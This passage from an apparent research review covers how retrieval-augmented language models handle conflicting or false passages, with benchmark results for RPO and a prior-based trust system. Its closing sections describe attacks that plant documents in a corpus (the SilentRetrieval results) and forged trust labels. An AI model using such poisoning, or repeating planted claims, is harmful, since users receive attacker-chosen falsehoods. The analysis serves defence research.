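
RPO uses the shared prompt and adds a term for the retrieved text D, which has |D| tokens:

loss = −log σ( gap in implicit reward ± (β/|D|) · log(π(D)/ref(D)) )

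Here π(D) is the probability the model gives to the passages after reading only the question. The sign is plus when the answer based on the passages is right and minus when the answer from memory is right. Training therefore makes helpful passages more probable and misleading ones less probable. Dividing by the number of tokens stops long passages from dominating the loss.

Yan and Ling derive the term by treating the passages as part of the model's output, so that good retrieval is rewarded along with a good answer. But this is not quite consistent with the rest of the loss, where both answers come with the same passages. The new term should then appear on both sides and cancel. It is better understood as extra training in recognising relevant text, which may help because the model uses the same weights to generate the answer.

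In practice it did help. The table gives Llama-2-7B's accuracy on four sets of questions. RGB is a benchmark for answering from retrieved passages.

| Training | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | RGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 22.0 | 52.5 | 91.6 |
| SFT only | 51.3 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 94.6 |
| RPO without the retrieval term | 53.6 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 96.3 |
| Full RPO | 55.8 | 45.3 | 57.6 | 97.3 |

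The retrieval term added 1 to 6 points, and RPO also improved the newer Llama-3-8B by 4 to 11 points over plain retrieval. These results come from ordinary retrieval, where correct passages greatly outnumber cases in which only the model's memory is right, so much of the gain could come from reading good passages better. However, Yan and Ling report improvement on both kinds of conflict.

### Setting trust with a stated prior

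All of these methods fix a policy during training, and Pham and Tran argue that no fixed policy can be right everywhere. They score a system +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Let π now stand for the share of passages whose answer is right, rather than for a model. Any fixed rule then scores

S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

where S(1) is its score when passages are right and S(0) its score when they are wrong. This is a straight line. Suppose a model's memory is right on 60% of questions. Always answering from memory scores 0.2 whatever the passages are like, while always following the passage scores 2π − 1. If 90% of passages are right, following them scores 0.8. If only 30% are, it scores −0.4. A system that knew π could switch between the two rules at 60% and match the better one at every point.

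How much a passage changes the model's next-word predictions is a poor guide to whether the passage is right, because a large change shows only that the passage and the model's own knowledge disagree. Pham and Tran tested AdaCAD, a decoding method that pushes the model harder towards the passage as this disagreement grows. With false passages, the average push was almost the same on questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly by itself (0.375) as on those it couldn't (0.367). On 267 questions that the model could answer correctly by itself, a false passage led to a wrong answer 20% of the time with ordinary decoding and 70% with AdaCAD.

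Their own system keeps the language model frozen and adds components around it. The model writes down relevant facts that it knows, several times over, and a small network estimates how reliable each one is. The model then states separately what the passage says and what it knows. Finally, a classifier gives each candidate answer a probability P of being right and adjusts the candidates that come from the passage:

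log-odds of P′ = log-odds of P + log-odds of π − log-odds of 0.25

The 0.25 is the share of cases with a simply correct context in the classifier's training data. If a passage's answer starts with a probability of P = 0.4, the user can raise it to 0.95 by setting π to 0.9, or lower it to 0.18 by setting π to 0.1. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability is above one half, and otherwise declines to answer.

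Pham and Tran tested this on GRACE, a benchmark they built from Wikidata that presents the same question with correct facts, a missing fact, false facts, or a mix of true and false facts. On a scale from −100 (all answers wrong) to 100 (all answers right), the system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. Its lead was 21 points when equal numbers of contexts were right and wrong. The lead disappeared when nearly all contexts were right, because following the context is then close to ideal.

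The system was given the true value of π in these mixtures, which a real search engine wouldn't have. A developer could estimate it by checking a sample of retrieved passages, but the estimate might not hold for a new topic. The gains shrank or vanished outside GRACE. On ClashEval, where 89% of documents contain an error, the Llama version scored −29.1. This beat most of the other methods but was well behind the −9.5 of a method that ignores the document and often declines to answer. On questions about housing law, which the model mostly couldn't answer from memory, the Qwen version scored 2.0, while an ordinary single-prompt reader scored 11.4.

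The idea could also resolve the contradiction between the two sets of preference pairs. A developer could add a line to each prompt stating how far to trust the source, and leave the question, passage and both answers unchanged. The developer would mark the passage's answer as preferred when the line describes the passage as coming from the current official record, and the correct answer the model learned in training when the line describes the passage as an unchecked web page. As in the strike and flood example, a model that always favours one answer would get one of the two pairs wrong. None of the methods described here trains on such pairs, so it is unknown whether the training would carry over to new sources.

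### Planted documents

A retrieved passage may contain an honest error, but someone can also write a false passage so that a system retrieves and repeats it. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, tested documents that read naturally and support a chosen false answer. When one such document was planted for each question from Natural Questions, it reached the top ten results for 85% of questions, and the attack succeeded for 57.5%. On MS MARCO, with 8.8 million passages to search, the figures were 81% and 55%. Defences in both the search step and the generator reduced the success rate to 25.6%, but made answers take six times as long. Against the strongest combination of defences that Qian tried, 21.3% of attacks still succeeded.

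A faithfulness score does not protect against a planted claim, since an answer that repeats the claim still counts as faithful. A prior like Pham and Tran's does not help much either, because it describes how often passages are right on average, while an attacker chooses which question to target. A collection in which 99% of documents are accurate can still return a false one every time somebody asks about a particular company.

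No published study seems to measure the effect of planted documents on the same model before and after faithfulness training. In the nearest evidence, the effect of training depends on the labels. Bi and colleagues' models followed false passages much more often after Context-DPO training, and the same would probably be true of planted passages. SCOPE reduced the flip rate for hints presented as retrieved documents from 52% to 25% on Qwen3-4B and from 45% to 30% on Llama-3.2-3B. But these hints mostly state a wrong answer, whereas an attacker can supply invented evidence and adjust it until it works. Sun and colleagues say explicitly that theirs is not a security setting.

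The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could test a model on the same planted documents before and after training with each kind of label, and record how often the attack succeeds and how well the model still uses genuine documents. Without the second measurement, a model that had learned to ignore every document would look secure.

Until someone tests this, a developer who trains a model to follow retrieved passages should assume that the model will also follow planted passages more often. That risk is tolerable for a company handbook that only a few people can edit, but much greater for the open web, where anyone can publish a page. Any line in the prompt about how far to trust a source also has to come from the developer and stay separate from the retrieved text. Otherwise, an attacker could write that the planted page is the official record.
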